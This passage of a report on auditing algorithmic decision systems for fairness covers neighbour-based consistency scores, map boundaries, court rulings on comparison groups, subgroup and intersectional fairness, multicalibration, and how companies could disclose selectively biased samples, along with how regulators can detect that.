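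Maity also shows that no smaller multiple of ε would work in every case. With k = 2 and a year worth one point, Ana's neighbours are at distances 2 and 4, and the next applicant is at distance 5. Her margin is 1, so the guarantee covers only errors below a quarter of a point. Rounding test scores to whole numbers can change them by up to half a point, which is enough to replace Dan with Ed and raise Ana's consistency score from 0.5 to 1.

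When neighbours do change, Maity limits the effect on the score. For an average over k neighbours:

change in score ≤ (M / k) × number of people who enter or leave the neighbourhood

M is the largest size that a single comparison can have, which is 1 for the consistency score. Replacing one neighbour counts twice, because one person leaves and another enters, so with k = 10 one replacement gives a limit of 0.2. The consistency score can actually change by at most 0.1, because only one of the ten comparisons changes, and by no more than 1.

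Maity tested the theory on three standard datasets, covering income, bank marketing and COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. At the largest error tested, 76.5% of people kept all ten neighbours in the income data, 70.5% in the bank data and 51.5% in the COMPAS data. Yet the average change in score was below 0.005 in all three, at most 5% of the theoretical limit. This suggests that random noise changes scores little on average, but an average can hide large changes for people close to the cutoff for acceptance, who are most likely to complain.

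Maity's theory is about noise in the data. Applying it to deliberate choices is an inference, but parts of it seem to carry over. The guarantee holds for every movement within ε, so it also covers a company that makes small, calculated edits to records without changing any decisions. The limit on the change in score depends only on which neighbours enter or leave, so it should also hold if an auditor switches to another distance measure and keeps k the same. In Ana's case at k = 2, the switch replaces Dan with Ed, so the limit is 1, and the score changes by 0.5.

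However, the margin does not protect against such a switch. Counting a year as 10 points moves Dan from distance 4 to distance 31, a far larger change than any plausible recording error would cause. The theory does not cover changes in k.

### Drawing the boundaries of an area

An auditor has to divide the map into areas to check whether a lender treats some places worse than others. The statistics for these areas depend on their size and on where their boundaries run, which geographers call the modifiable areal unit problem.

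*Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues, 2026) shows how the verdict can depend on the way an auditor divides a map. In its example, 28 of 52 people (54%) receive a negative decision, but in one small part of the map the rate is 90%. If the auditor divides the map into two areas, the one containing this cluster has a negative rate of 57%, close to the overall rate, so nothing looks wrong. Dividing the map into four side-by-side strips isolates the cluster and reveals the problem, but running the strips in the other direction hides it again.

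Xie, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness by “Where”*, proposed dividing a region into areas using many different grids instead of one. They measure how much a system's accuracy varies between the areas of each grid, then average the results. A lower average is meant to indicate a fairer system. They developed the method for satellite images of farmland, where areas of equal size contain about the same number of data points.

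Sacharidis, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Spatial Fairness*, applied the averaging method to two datasets of 10,000 decisions each. In the first, people were at real, unevenly spread locations in Florida, and each had a 50% chance of a positive decision. In the second, the positive rate was about 67% in the left half of the map and 33% in the right half. Averaged over 100 grids, the score was 0.0522 for the fair data and 0.0431 for the unfair data, so the method wrongly rated the fair data as less fair.

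Chance explains the result. In an area with only one or two people, the positive rate is often 0% or 100% even if the system is fair, and many areas in the Florida data were this small. The unfair data were spread evenly, averaging about 16 people per area. The real difference of 33 points between the halves contributes about 0.028 to the variance, and chance variation in areas of that size adds about 0.014, for a total close to the reported 0.0431. For the fair data, the whole 0.0522 is due to chance.

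Sacharidis and colleagues replace the average with a scan statistic, a method that epidemiologists use to find clusters of disease. It has three steps:

1. For each area on a list, compare the positive rate inside the area with the rate outside, and calculate how much better two separate rates explain the decisions than a single rate does.
2. Take the area where this improvement is largest.
3. Simulate many sets of decisions that are fair by design, search each in the same way, and count how often the largest improvement is at least as big as the real one.

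If this rarely happens, the test rejects fairness. (One sentence in the paper states this rule backwards, but the paper's results follow the correct version.) The test classified both datasets correctly.

Sacharidis and colleagues also tested 206,418 mortgage decisions by Bank of America from 2021, 62% of them approvals. On a 100 by 50 grid, the scan found 59 areas with significantly different approval rates. The strongest case was in northern California, where the bank approved 84% of almost 8,000 applications. The averaging method ranked a part of Iowa with five applications, all denied, among the most suspicious areas. The scan's result is much better supported, but it shows only that approval rates differed. The test did not adjust for income or credit history, and the California area did better than the rest of the country, so establishing whether the bank treated anyone unfairly would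 take further investigation.

A scan's result still depends on the list of areas, so a company could choose a list that misses the problem. Lettich and colleagues measured how much a longer list helps. They simulated 100,000 people moving around Atlanta and created thousands of datasets in which a system mistreated people who spent time in particular combinations of places. They then searched with 40 grids, made up of eight cell sizes in five positions each. Coarse grids were generally better at detecting the mistreatment and fine grids at locating it, but no single grid was best throughout.

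Combining all 40 grids detected the problem in 99.8% of datasets when 400 people faced a gap of 40 percentage points, but in only 45.1% when the gap was 20 points. With the 40-point gap, on average only 19% of the people flagged were in the mistreated group. Using many grids therefore makes it harder to hide a large disparity by drawing a convenient map, but it does a poor job of identifying who was affected.

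### How courts choose the comparison group

Courts faced the boundary problem long before it arose in audits of algorithms. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the federal government accused a school district in the suburbs of St. Louis of discriminating against Black teachers. Fewer than 2% of its teachers were Black. The trial court compared this share with the share of Black pupils in the district, just over 2%, and found no discrimination. The Supreme Court held that the right comparison was with qualified teachers in the relevant labour market, but it did not settle whether that market included the city of St. Louis.

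Over two school years, Hazelwood hired 405 teachers, 15 of them Black. The Court worked out what each version of the labour market would imply:

| Labour market | Black share of teachers | Expected Black hires | Gap between expected and actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis County without the city | 5.7% | 23 | Less than 2 standard deviations |
| County and city together | 15.4% | 62 | More than 6 standard deviations |

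The Court treated gaps of more than two or three standard deviations as hard to attribute to chance. The case against Hazelwood was therefore very strong if the comparison included the city, and doubtful if it did not. The trial court had instead compared the district's teachers with its pupils. Hiring Black teachers in proportion to Black pupils would have meant hiring only about nine, fewer than the district did.

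The justices sent the case back without choosing between the two figures. They asked for further fact-finding on questions such as whether the city's policy of seeking a teaching staff that was half Black had drawn away teachers who would otherwise have applied to Hazelwood. Justice Stevens, dissenting, would have included the city because about a third of the teachers Hazelwood hired had lived there. He added that even with the lower figure, chance would produce a shortfall that large only about 5% of the time, according to a clerk's calculation. The conclusion therefore depended heavily on both the choice of labour market and the threshold for how unlikely a shortfall had to be.

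*Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) concerned the stage at which to compare candidates. Connecticut used a written test as the first step in choosing supervisors. Of the Black candidates, 26 of 48 passed (54%), compared with 206 of 259 white candidates (80%), an impact ratio of 0.68. Over the whole process, however, Black candidates did better. The state promoted 11 of the 48 Black candidates who took the test (23%) and 35 of the 259 white candidates (13.5%).

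The state argued that this final result, or "bottom line", was a complete defence. The Supreme Court disagreed, five to four, holding that Title VII protects each person's opportunity to compete, so the success of other Black candidates did not make up for a test that had unfairly excluded the four who sued. The dissenters argued that a claim based on group statistics should depend on how the group fared overall. The federal guidelines were lenient towards processes with an even overall result, but the majority treated this as an enforcement policy, not a defence in court.

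The UK Supreme Court has a more general rule for choosing the comparison group, which British lawyers call the pool. *Essop v Home Office* (2017) dealt with two cases together. In the first, civil servants challenged a promotion exam in which the pass rate of Black and minority ethnic candidates was about 40% of the white rate. Nobody could explain the gap, and the court held that the claimants did not have to, because they only had to show that the exam put their group at a disadvantage.

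The second case concerned a Muslim prison chaplain whose pay depended on length of service. The prison service had employed Muslim chaplains on salaries only since 2002, so on average they had served for less time than Christian chaplains and earned less. An appeal tribunal had compared only the chaplains hired since 2002 and so found no disadvantage. The Supreme Court held that the comparison pool should normally contain everyone affected by the rule, whether it helps or harms them, which here included the longer-serving chaplains. The choice of pool determined only whether there was a disparity, and the chaplain still lost because the court accepted that the pay system was justified while the service was phasing in a shorter pay scale.

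### What these rules offer an audit of an AI system

The rule in *Essop* applies most directly to AI decision systems. If a company uses software to score job applications, the pool is everyone whose application the software scored. The company could not leave out older applications or count only the people who reached an interview. The rule also suits systems that are hard to interpret, since a claimant can show a disparity without explaining how the model produced it.

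A company can still influence the pool by how it describes the practice. Suppose a hiring system first removes applicants who lack a certain qualification and then ranks the rest. If the company presents only the ranking as the practice, the pool excludes everyone removed at the first step. The approach in *Teal* prevents this by requiring a separate comparison at each step that can exclude people. Under that approach, a disparity in an automated filter still counts even if a human reviewer later evens out the final numbers.

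*Hazelwood* is most useful when the list of applicants is incomplete. If software decides who sees a job advertisement, equal acceptance rates among applicants don't account for people who never saw it. An auditor then needs a benchmark from outside the company's records, such as qualified workers within commuting distance, and has to justify the benchmark's boundaries with evidence about where people work. Reporting the result for each plausible boundary, as the Court did, would show readers how much the result depends on that choice.

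None of these cases establishes how an auditor should set k or measure similarity. The UK's Equality Act requires that there be no material difference between the circumstances of the people compared, but this leaves open which differences are material, and an auditor has to decide that to choose a distance measure.

The American rules also have less government support than before. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact law, which covers practices that appear neutral but have unequal effects. The EEOC moved to close its pending disparate-impact charges by the end of September 2025. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact regulations for organisations that receive federal money. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of June 2026 further narrowed the executive branch's reading of Title VII.

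These measures change what federal agencies do, but they do not bind the courts or repeal the statute. Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII in 1991, and private claimants can still rely on it and on *Teal*. They must normally point to a specific practice, but they can treat a whole decision process as one practice if they show that its parts cannot be separated for analysis. This might help people challenging a model that combines hundreds of inputs. The change in policy affects *Hazelwood* less, because the government used the statistics in that case as evidence of intentional discrimination, which remains unlawful under any reading of Title VII.

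## Can a system be fair to every listed group and unfair to their combinations?

Even when a company and an auditor agree on whom to include in a comparison, somebody has to decide which groups the report will list. A system can treat every listed group equally and still reject everyone in some combination of those groups. Suppose that 400 people apply for a job, 100 from each combination of two races and two sexes, and the system accepts only Black men and white women:

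| | Men | Women | Acceptance rate by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Acceptance rate by sex | 50% | 50% | |

A hiring rule can have an impact ratio of 1 for race and 1 for sex while giving Black women and white men no chance of getting the job. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) describe such a rule in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. They named the problem by analogy with drawing electoral districts to favour a party, and they note that it can be intentional or inadvertent.

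Milder versions are just as hard to see. If the system accepted 40% of Black men and white women and 20% of everyone else, it would accept 30% of each race and each sex. An employer that kept separate records by race and by sex would find no disparity, although some applicants were half as likely to be accepted as others.

### A definition that covers many subgroups

Kearns and colleagues propose checking a large collection of subgroups instead of a short list. A system satisfies subgroup fairness at level γ if, for every subgroup in the collection:

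subgroup's share of the population × |overall acceptance rate − subgroup's acceptance rate| ≤ γ

In the example, Black women are a quarter of the applicants and their acceptance rate is 50 percentage points below the overall rate, so the product is 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125.

The collection cannot contain every possible set of people, because any system that makes mistakes is unfair to the set of people it wrongly rejected, and an auditor can only identify that set afterwards. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the collection to groups that a relatively simple rule on protected attributes can define, such as "Black and female and over 40".

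Multiplying the gap by group size allows larger gaps for smaller groups. With γ = 0.01 and an overall acceptance rate of 50%, a subgroup with 20% of the applicants may differ from the overall rate by at most 5 points. A subgroup with 1% of the applicants may have an acceptance rate of zero, since 0.01 × 0.50 is 0.005, which is below γ. Kearns and colleagues defend the weighting because nobody can estimate a rate accurately from a handful of people. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) repeats an objection by Gohar and Cheng that the weighting may leave small subgroups unprotected even when the system treats them very badly. Both points are right, but readers who see only the weighted figure can't tell a small group with a large disparity from a large group with a small one, so an auditor should publish the size and the gap separately.

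### Why checking every subgroup is hard

The number of subgroups grows quickly with the number of attributes. A rule that defines a subgroup can require, exclude or ignore each yes-or-no attribute, so ten attributes give about 59,000 groups and twenty give about 3.5 billion.

A cleverer method than checking them one by one would have to solve a known hard problem. Kearns and colleagues proved that auditing a collection of subgroups is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the task of finding a rule that predicts labels somewhat better than guessing when no available rule may be perfect. When the system accepts half of all people, the connection works as follows:

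1. The auditor treats the system's decisions as labels and tries to predict them from protected attributes alone.
2. If some subgroup violates the definition by γ, then membership of that subgroup, or its opposite, predicts the decisions with an accuracy of at least 50% plus γ. In the example, predicting "accepted" for Black men and "rejected" for everyone else is right 75% of the time.
3. Conversely, any rule that beats 50% picks out a subgroup whose acceptance rate differs from the overall rate.

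A fast method that always found unfair subgroups would therefore also be a fast learning method. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no such method exists for combinations of yes-or-no attributes, or for groups defined by a weighted sum of attributes. The difficulty is in the computation, since the data needed to estimate the size-weighted gaps grows only in proportion to the number of attributes.

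Here the auditor's task is the hard one, whereas in the network results described earlier the hard task was arranging a misleading picture. Like those results, this one describes the worst case, and ordinary learning software often solves problems of this kind on real data. But it means that a search that finds no unfairly treated subgroup may have missed one, while any subgroup it does find is evidence of unfairness that anyone can check.

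### What happened on real data

Kearns and colleagues also developed a way to train fairer systems through a game between two programs. A learner searches for an accurate classifier, and an auditor searches for the subgroup that the classifier treats most unequally. The method then penalizes the learner for that disparity in the next round.

They tested it on 1,994 US communities, predicting which were among the 30% with the most violent crime. The collection contained all groups definable by a weighted sum of 18 attributes, mostly about race, and the measure was the false positive rate, the share of lower-crime communities wrongly labelled high-crime. The most accurate classifiers had an error rate of about 12% and a violation of about 0.025. Removing all the unfairness the auditor could find raised the error to about 21%, compared with 30% for always predicting low crime. *An Empirical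 Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) reports a compromise that looks more attractive, in which the violation fell from 0.026 to below 0.005 while the error rose from 12% to 16%. For a subgroup with 10% of the population, this would cut a 26-point difference in false positive rates to less than 5 points.

In this later study, the researchers also found that fairness gerrymandering sometimes arises unintentionally with standard methods. On four datasets, they trained classifiers to equalise false positive rates for single attributes such as race or sex, then searched for unfair subgroups. On three of the datasets, these classifiers were much less fair to subgroups than ones trained for subgroup fairness. On the fourth, about law students, making classifiers fair on single attributes also made them largely fair to subgroups.

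The experiments have two weaknesses. On census income data, training had not settled after about 180,000 rounds. The researchers also measured fairness on the same records they used for training, and one dataset had only 396 students, so some of the disparities and improvements may not carry over to new people. To check whether the auditor was missing unfair subgroups, they exhaustively examined 400 subgroups of the crime data. The largest violation among them fell from 0.028 to less than 0.0028.

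### How pooling hides a disparity

Adding up results from different places can conceal a disparity too. Suppose two employers use the same hiring software:

| | Group A accepted | Group B accepted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 20 of 25 (80%) | 45 of 75 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Employer 2 | 30 of 75 (40%) | 5 of 25 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Both together | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 1.00 |

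Group B does worse at both employers. The pooled rates match because three-quarters of group B applied to employer 1, which accepts a larger share of applicants, while three-quarters of group A applied to employer 2. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Checking more combinations of race, sex and age would not reveal it, because the employer is not a protected attribute.

A software vendor that publishes one figure for all its customers could benefit from this unintentionally. An applicant needs the figure for the employer they applied to. Similarly, in *Connecticut v. Teal*, a balanced final result did not excuse a test with unequal pass rates.

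The problem with separate figures is that each rests on fewer people. If an employer treated both groups equally, chance alone would produce a gap as large as either of these about 7% of the time, so neither employer's figures would be conclusive. An auditor can address this problem by comparing the groups within each employer and then combining the evidence. Under a standard test of this kind, chance alone would produce a combined disparity this large only about 1% of the time.

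Pooling can also create an apparent disparity. If employer 1 accepted 60% of each group and employer 2 accepted 20% of each, the same applicants would have pooled acceptance rates of 30% in group A and 50% in group B. The impact ratio would be 0.6, although both employers treated the groups equally.

### Accurate scores for every subgroup

Many systems produce a score, such as the probability that a person will repay a loan, before anyone makes a decision. Scores are calibrated if they match how often people repay, so that about 30% of people with a score of 0.3 do. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, point out that a lender's scores can be calibrated for a community and still harm its qualified members. Suppose half of the community would repay with 90% probability and the other half with 10%. If the lender gives everyone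 a score of 0.5, the scores are calibrated because half of the loans to this community would be repaid. But the reliable borrowers look far riskier than they are.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a remedy called multicalibration, which requires scores to be calibrated within every subgroup in a rich collection. If a simple rule applied to the available data can identify a community's reliable borrowers, the lender can no longer give them the community's average score. They showed that one can make any existing predictor multicalibrated without increasing its squared error. Learning such a predictor is in general as hard as weak agnostic learning, the same problem that limits subgroup audits.

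Multicalibration concerns accuracy, so it does not guarantee equal acceptance rates. If one group repays less often in the data, accurate scores will reflect that, even if past discrimination caused the difference. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say they address bias introduced in learning from data, and take the data themselves as the benchmark. A company could therefore truthfully report both a multicalibrated score and a large gap in acceptance rates between groups.

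The guarantee also needs more data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that the number of records needed grows roughly as 1/ε³, where ε is the permitted error, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. For an error of 0.01, that means roughly a million records instead of ten thousand, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The higher rate applies when the number of groups grows as the permitted error shrinks. For a fixed list of groups, the rate is still 1/ε², because one can estimate an average for each combination of memberships, although ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations.

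Okoroafor (2026) proved in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* that, for some collections of groups, a developer can efficiently learn a multicalibrated predictor, but a regulator cannot efficiently estimate a given predictor's multicalibration error, even approximately, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. The error is easier to estimate for a stricter version, swap multicalibration, which lets the auditor pick a different subgroup for each value of the predictor's score. A predictor that passes the stricter check also meets the ordinary standard, but one that fails may or may not meet it.

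*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of multicalibration that Meta runs in hundreds of models. Engineers choose which attributes matter, and the software finds the subgroups with inaccurate scores. Tax and colleagues developed it partly because engineers struggle to specify which groups need protection. The software beat an older correction method in 24 of 27 live comparisons, but the reported gains are mostly in predictive performance. The results show that multicalibration is practical, but they provide little evidence about whether Meta's decisions are fair to protected groups.

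### When small groups produce false alarms

Breaking results down into smaller groups creates the opposite danger, that chance differences will look like unfairness. Suppose a system gives everyone a 40% chance of acceptance, and an auditor flags any group whose rate is below four-fifths of that, or 32%. A group of 30 is flagged if nine or fewer people are accepted, which happens by chance about 18% of the time. With 20 such groups, the auditor will almost certainly flag at least one.

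Stricter rules reduce false alarms but miss more real disparities. The last column below is for a group whose true chance of acceptance is 30%, which is a real impact ratio of 0.75:

| Rule for flagging a group of 30 | False alarm in one fair group | At least one false alarm in 20 fair groups | Detects the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths rule (9 or fewer accepted) | 18% | 98% | 59% |
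| 5% significance test (7 or fewer accepted) | 4% | 59% | 28% |
| Same test, adjusted for 20 groups (4 or fewer accepted) | 0.2% | 3% | 3% |

No rule works well for groups of this size. The calculation also makes the four-fifths rule look better than it is, because it assumes the auditor knows the true 40% rate. In practice the rule compares each group's rate with the highest group's rate, which among 20 small groups will probably be well above 40% by chance.

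Ferrara and colleagues calculated how large a group must be for the rejection of all its members to show a statistically significant disadvantage. If a system rejects half of all people, a group of ten needs at least nine rejections to show a significant disadvantage. If it rejects 90%, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected. Many hiring systems reject most applicants, so they could turn away every member of a small group without the result being statistically significant.

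Detailed categories can leave few people in each combination. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) gives an example with six religions, seven races, 20 countries of origin and three sexual orientations. These form 2,520 combinations, so 100,000 applicants would average about 40 per combination. The paper adds that it is unclear when an auditor should stop dividing. Small subgroups are a particular problem for measures that compare the best-treated subgroup with the worst-treated one, because these measures require an estimate for every subgroup, as *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) notes.

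Leaving out small groups, as New York City's audit rules allow for small categories, avoids false alarms but leaves readers with no information about those people. A report can instead give the number of people in each group and a confidence interval, the range of true disparities compatible with the data, so that readers can tell "no disparity" apart from "too few people to know".

### Bounds that hold for all groups at once

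An ordinary 95% confidence interval is wrong about one time in 20, so a report with hundreds of them will contain many errors. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, calculate bounds that are all correct together with a chosen probability. The method has three steps:

1. Draw many new datasets of the same size from the audit records, allowing repeats.
2. In each, calculate how far every group's disparity moves from its original value, adjust the movement for group size, and keep the largest.
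3. Set the margins so that this largest movement stays within them in, say, 95% of the draws.

The bounds hold for every group in the collection, so they remain valid even if a company looks at all the results and publishes only the flattering ones. The company therefore can't pass off a lucky fluctuation as proof of fairness. It can still leave out a group that its system treats badly, so the auditor has to publish the results for the whole collection.

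The drawback is weak evidence for small groups and small samples. In one simulation, Cherian and Candès tried to certify parts of a population where a model's error was below a limit. With 100 records, their improved method certified only 15% of the parts whose error was in fact below the limit, and with 1,600 records it certified 74%. With the settings they recommend, halving a group's size widens its margin by about 41% if the group remains above 1% of the records, and quadruples it if the group was already below 1%.

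Cherian and Candès use a more lenient standard for flagging possible problems, because they reason that wrongly flagging a problem does less harm than wrongly certifying fairness. The standard limits the expected share of wrong flags, for example to 10%. They applied it to records of 6,781 people scored by COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, and looked for groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average. The method flagged nearly every subgroup of people under 25. Among Black defendants, it traced the disparity mainly to the young, a pattern that an audit by race alone would have missed.

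*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) compares systems using a score that counts only the part of each subgroup's disparity that chance cannot plausibly explain. If the estimated gap is 15 points and its confidence interval runs from 2 to 28 points, the subgroup contributes 2 points. If the interval includes zero, the subgroup contributes nothing.

This makes sense as a guide for training, where correcting random noise would needlessly reduce accuracy. But a company could manipulate it as a published measure, because the overall score is an average across subgroups. Suppose an audit covers four groups, of which one contributes 10 points and the others contribute none, so the average is 2.5. If the company adds 36 groups that are too small to contribute any points, the average falls to 0.25, although the system has not changed. An auditor could prevent this by fixing the list of groups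 in advance or by reporting the largest contribution as well as the average.

### Choosing the measure after seeing the results

A company that can pick its groups can often pick its fairness measure too. With 20 groups and eight measures, it has 160 results to choose from. Some will look good by chance, and others because the measure covers something the system does well.

The best-known dispute of this kind is over the risk tool COMPAS. ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that the right measure was predictive parity, meaning that people with a high-risk label reoffend equally often in each group. Cherian and Candès found support for both sides in the same data. They found disparities in false positives, but they also showed with 90% confidence that Black defendants labelled high-risk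 were at least 1.9 percentage points more likely to reoffend than white defendants with that label. By Northpointe's measure, then, the label was at least as reliable for Black defendants overall.

Northpointe chose a measure that favoured its product, but that does not establish bad faith. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, when groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally cannot be calibrated for each group and also have equal error rates. Any developer of such a score will fail one of the two measures and can make a serious argument for the other.

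People with no commercial interest also disagree about measures. In *I think this is fair* (2025), participants could choose among eight standard measures or define their own. They most often chose counterfactual fairness, which tests whether a decision would stay the same if a person's protected characteristic were different. Custom measures came second, and participants typically used two or three measures each. Repairing a system can also favour one measure by accident. *FairFLRep* (2025), a study of methods for repairing neural networks, warns that a repair that greatly reduces the difference between groups' rates may improve their ratio less.

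These two studies concern honest disagreement and side effects, and the experiments by Kearns and colleagues also produced unfair subgroups unintentionally. None of them measures how often companies select groups or metrics to mislead. But the arithmetic is the same regardless of intent. An auditor who chooses the groups, measures and level of pooling before seeing any results removes the opportunity to mislead, whether deliberately or by accident.

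## Can a company's own sample of cases prove that its system is fair?

Fixing the groups and measures in advance does not help much if the company then picks the cases. In *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019) considered a company that wants to win public trust. Outsiders cannot check a fairness score published alone, and publishing all the records may expose confidential information, so the company publishes a subset of its past decisions, from which anyone can compute the parity gap. Fukuchi and colleagues showed that the company can select a subset that has almost no parity gap and still closely resembles the full set.

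The only way to discover such a selection is to compare the subset with something else.

### What a representativeness test compares

A representativeness test assumes that the company drew its cases at random. It measures how far the sample differs from reference data and calculates how often a random draw would differ at least as much. If that would happen less than, say, 5% of the time, the test rejects the assumption.

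The simplest version counts the accepted and rejected people in each group. Suppose that 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and the system accepts 40% of group A and 30% of group B. The impact ratio is 0.75. The company discloses a sample with equal numbers from each group and an acceptance rate of 40% in both, so the sample's impact ratio is 1.

| Cases disclosed | Extra acceptances in group B | Chance that a random draw would differ at least this much |
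|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 47% |
| 200 | 10 | 15% |
| 400 | 20 | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 50 | Less than one in a billion |

A sample of 100 or 200 would pass the test, and a sample of 400 or more would fail.

The test is much weaker if the company only needs to reach the four-fifths threshold. In a sample of 400, four extra acceptances in group B would raise the ratio from 0.75 to 0.80, and a random draw would differ from the full records by at least that much 92% of the time. About 30% of random samples of that size would have a ratio of 0.80 or more. A sample that narrowly passes is therefore weak evidence of fairness, no matter who drew it.

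Other versions of the test compare more of each record, such as age, income or postcode. They can catch a selection that kept the four counts plausible but distorted these other details.

### Why an outsider cannot run the test

Every version needs reference data, either the full records or an independent random sample from the same population. A member of the public has only the sample the company published. They could compare its ages or postcodes with census figures, but a bank's applicants may not resemble the general population, and census data don't include the bank's decisions.

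Fukuchi and colleagues gave their detector an independent sample of people, which a member of the public would not have, but not the decisions about those people. For a simulated loan dataset with a parity gap of 0.2, they also gave it the information that income was the only relevant feature apart from the protected one. The detector compared the incomes of 200 disclosed applicants with those of 200 others. When the disclosed applicants were selected in the way that was hardest to detect, the tests raised an alarm about 5% of the time, no more often than they would for honest samples. The researchers also selected 2,000 records from the COMPAS data on reoffending and 2,000 from Adult, a standard dataset for predicting high incomes. A suitably selected COMPAS sample was about as close to the reference data as an honest one, and the Adult results were similar.

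Fukuchi and colleagues concluded that such fraud is very difficult to detect in practice. The experiments support this for outsiders, but a detector who can see the decisions has a better chance. In the loan example, the system accepts 50% of one group and 70% of the other. Suppose the company discloses 200 of the 1,000 records, with an acceptance rate of 60% in both groups. A regulator holding all the records would find that a random sample differs this much from the full set only about 1% of the time. Fukuchi and colleagues also proved a limit on what an "ideal detector" who knows the true distribution can achieve, but the proof covers only the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distribution of a single measurement such as income.

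### What a regulator with the full data can catch

Lafargue and colleagues gave their simulated regulator the full dataset, including the decisions, and seven tests. Some tests compared only groups and decisions, and others compared whole records. The researchers trained a model on each of seven datasets and looked for samples that raised the impact ratio without failing any test. The Adult dataset had 5,000 records to sample from, and the others had 20,000 each. The table shows the highest impact ratios among samples that passed all seven tests.

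| Dataset | Ratio in the full data | Highest undetected ratio, 10% sample | Highest undetected ratio, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

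On four of the seven datasets, no undetected sample came close to the 0.8 threshold. A regulator with this much access could usually stop a company from presenting a very unequal system as fair. The income and travel systems were already near the threshold, so a small change was enough to reach it.

The ratio for the bank fraud data started at 0.35 and still reached 1.00, because the outcome occurred in only about 1% of cases. A 10% sample contains roughly 20 such outcomes, so a few of them determine the ratio. The same problem could arise in hiring, where an employer may accept very few applicants.

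Larger samples left less room for manipulation on every dataset. The effect was even clearer when Lafargue and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs of celebrities, using models whose ratios were about 0.35. With 10% samples, most of the selections they tried reached a ratio of at least 0.95 undetected, but with 20% samples none reached 0.70. They say that increasing the sample size is the most effective way to limit manipulation. They also recommend combining tests that measure different things, since one test often detects what another misses. This adds little computing time, as even the slowest test took only about half a minute on 4,000 cases.

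These figures come from simulations in which the company knew which tests the regulator would use. Each is the best result from 100 samples for a given setting, so luck affects the exact values. For example, when Lafargue and colleagues removed two of the tests, a few of the highest ratios fell, one by 0.06, even though removing tests can only make detection harder. The figures are also not upper limits, because a better selection method might escape the same tests.

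A regulator who only wants to know whether the system treats groups equally can use the full data and does not need the company's sample. The test is still useful for deciding whether the company misled its auditor, which affects liability. It can also help when the regulator has only an independent sample to compare with.

Someone also has to verify that the full dataset is complete. A company could remove records before handing it over, and every later comparison would then rely on incomplete data. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) explains that a digital signature shows who supplied an entry, and that a hash chain, which links each entry to the one before, can expose later edits. Neither shows that the company recorded everything. The paper cites an experiment on logs that an AI agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain flagged none of the 28 planted omissions and fabrications,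 while a log kept outside that software flagged all of them. For a hiring system, the equivalent of the outside log might be the job board's count of the applications it forwarded.

### Letting the auditor draw the sample

Lafargue and colleagues advise auditors not to let the company choose the cases, and to make sure they can see the full dataset or request more samples. If the auditor draws cases at random from a complete list, the company can't select them, so the auditor no longer needs to test whether the sample is representative. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* does this by shuffling the pool of cases and working through it in that order. When the measure concerns only people with a favourable true outcome, the auditor first restricts the pool to them, so that every case drawn contributes to the measure.

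The law does not always define a good sample. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) examines the European Union's rules for auditing large online platforms, which require both the sample size and the sampling method to be representative. Auditors must justify their choices, but representativeness has no universal definition, so a lot depends on their judgment and on whether readers can see their reasoning.

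A random sample can still be misleading by chance. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of a model that predicts reoffending, with a true parity gap of 7 percentage points against Black people. More than 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and 25% of samples of 500, showed a disadvantage for white people instead. Sampling error alone would probably produce this result in only about 1% of the larger samples and 5% of the smaller ones. The rest may be because each run also retrained the model and resampled the cases. Still, the paper's advice to distrust samples of fewer than about 1,000 people is reasonable for gaps of this size.

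Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, proved how far a company's help can reduce this cost. Suppose a company claims a certain acceptance rate, and the auditor must accept the claim if it is off by no more than 2 percentage points and reject it if it is off by 3 or more. The margin between these limits is 0.01. Ignoring constants, the auditor needs:

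- fresh random cases: 1 / margin² = 10,000
- cases to evaluate personally: 1 / margin = 100

The company evaluates the 10,000 cases, and the auditor checks about 100 of the results in a way that would probably expose a false total. But unless the rate is close to 0 or 1, no exchange between the auditor and the company can bring the number of cases evaluated below the order of 10,000. The result also assumes that the company finishes its model before anyone collects the cases and does not change it afterwards.

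### Objections from privacy and trade secrecy

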